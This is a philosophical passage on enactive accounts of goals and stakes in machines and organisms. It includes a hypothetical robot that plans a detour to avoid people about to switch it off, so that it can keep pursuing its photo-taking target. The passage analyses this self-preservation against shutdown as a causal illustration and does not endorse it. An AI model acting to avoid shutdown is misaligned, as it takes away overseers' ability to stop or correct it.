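The enactive argument also does not rule out machines in general. Bishop and Nasuto allow that a non-biological system could in principle have the right organization, and Froese and Ziemke offer their requirements as principles for building one. A machine that had to rebuild its own parts from materials it found could satisfy the second premise whatever it was made of. Switching it off would also be bad for it, which gives engineers a reason to hesitate before building it.

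A machine may act to stay on even if nothing matters to it. If the hill-climbing robot can plan ahead, it may take a detour to avoid anyone who is about to switch it off, because it can't take photographs when it is off. With a different target, it might have let itself be switched off, so by the difference-making test the target is a cause of the detour. An enactive theorist may be right to deny that the target is the robot's *own* goal, or that the robot cares about it, but the robot will still take the detour.

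The premise needed to link stakes to efficacy is also questionable for organisms. Froese himself argues that if constraints and physiology explain everything a living body does, its goals as such explain nothing, however much it has to lose. If he is right, having something at stake is not enough to give a bacterium's goals effects of their own. One could object that a goal can act through its physical realizer, but the same would then apply to the robot's goals.
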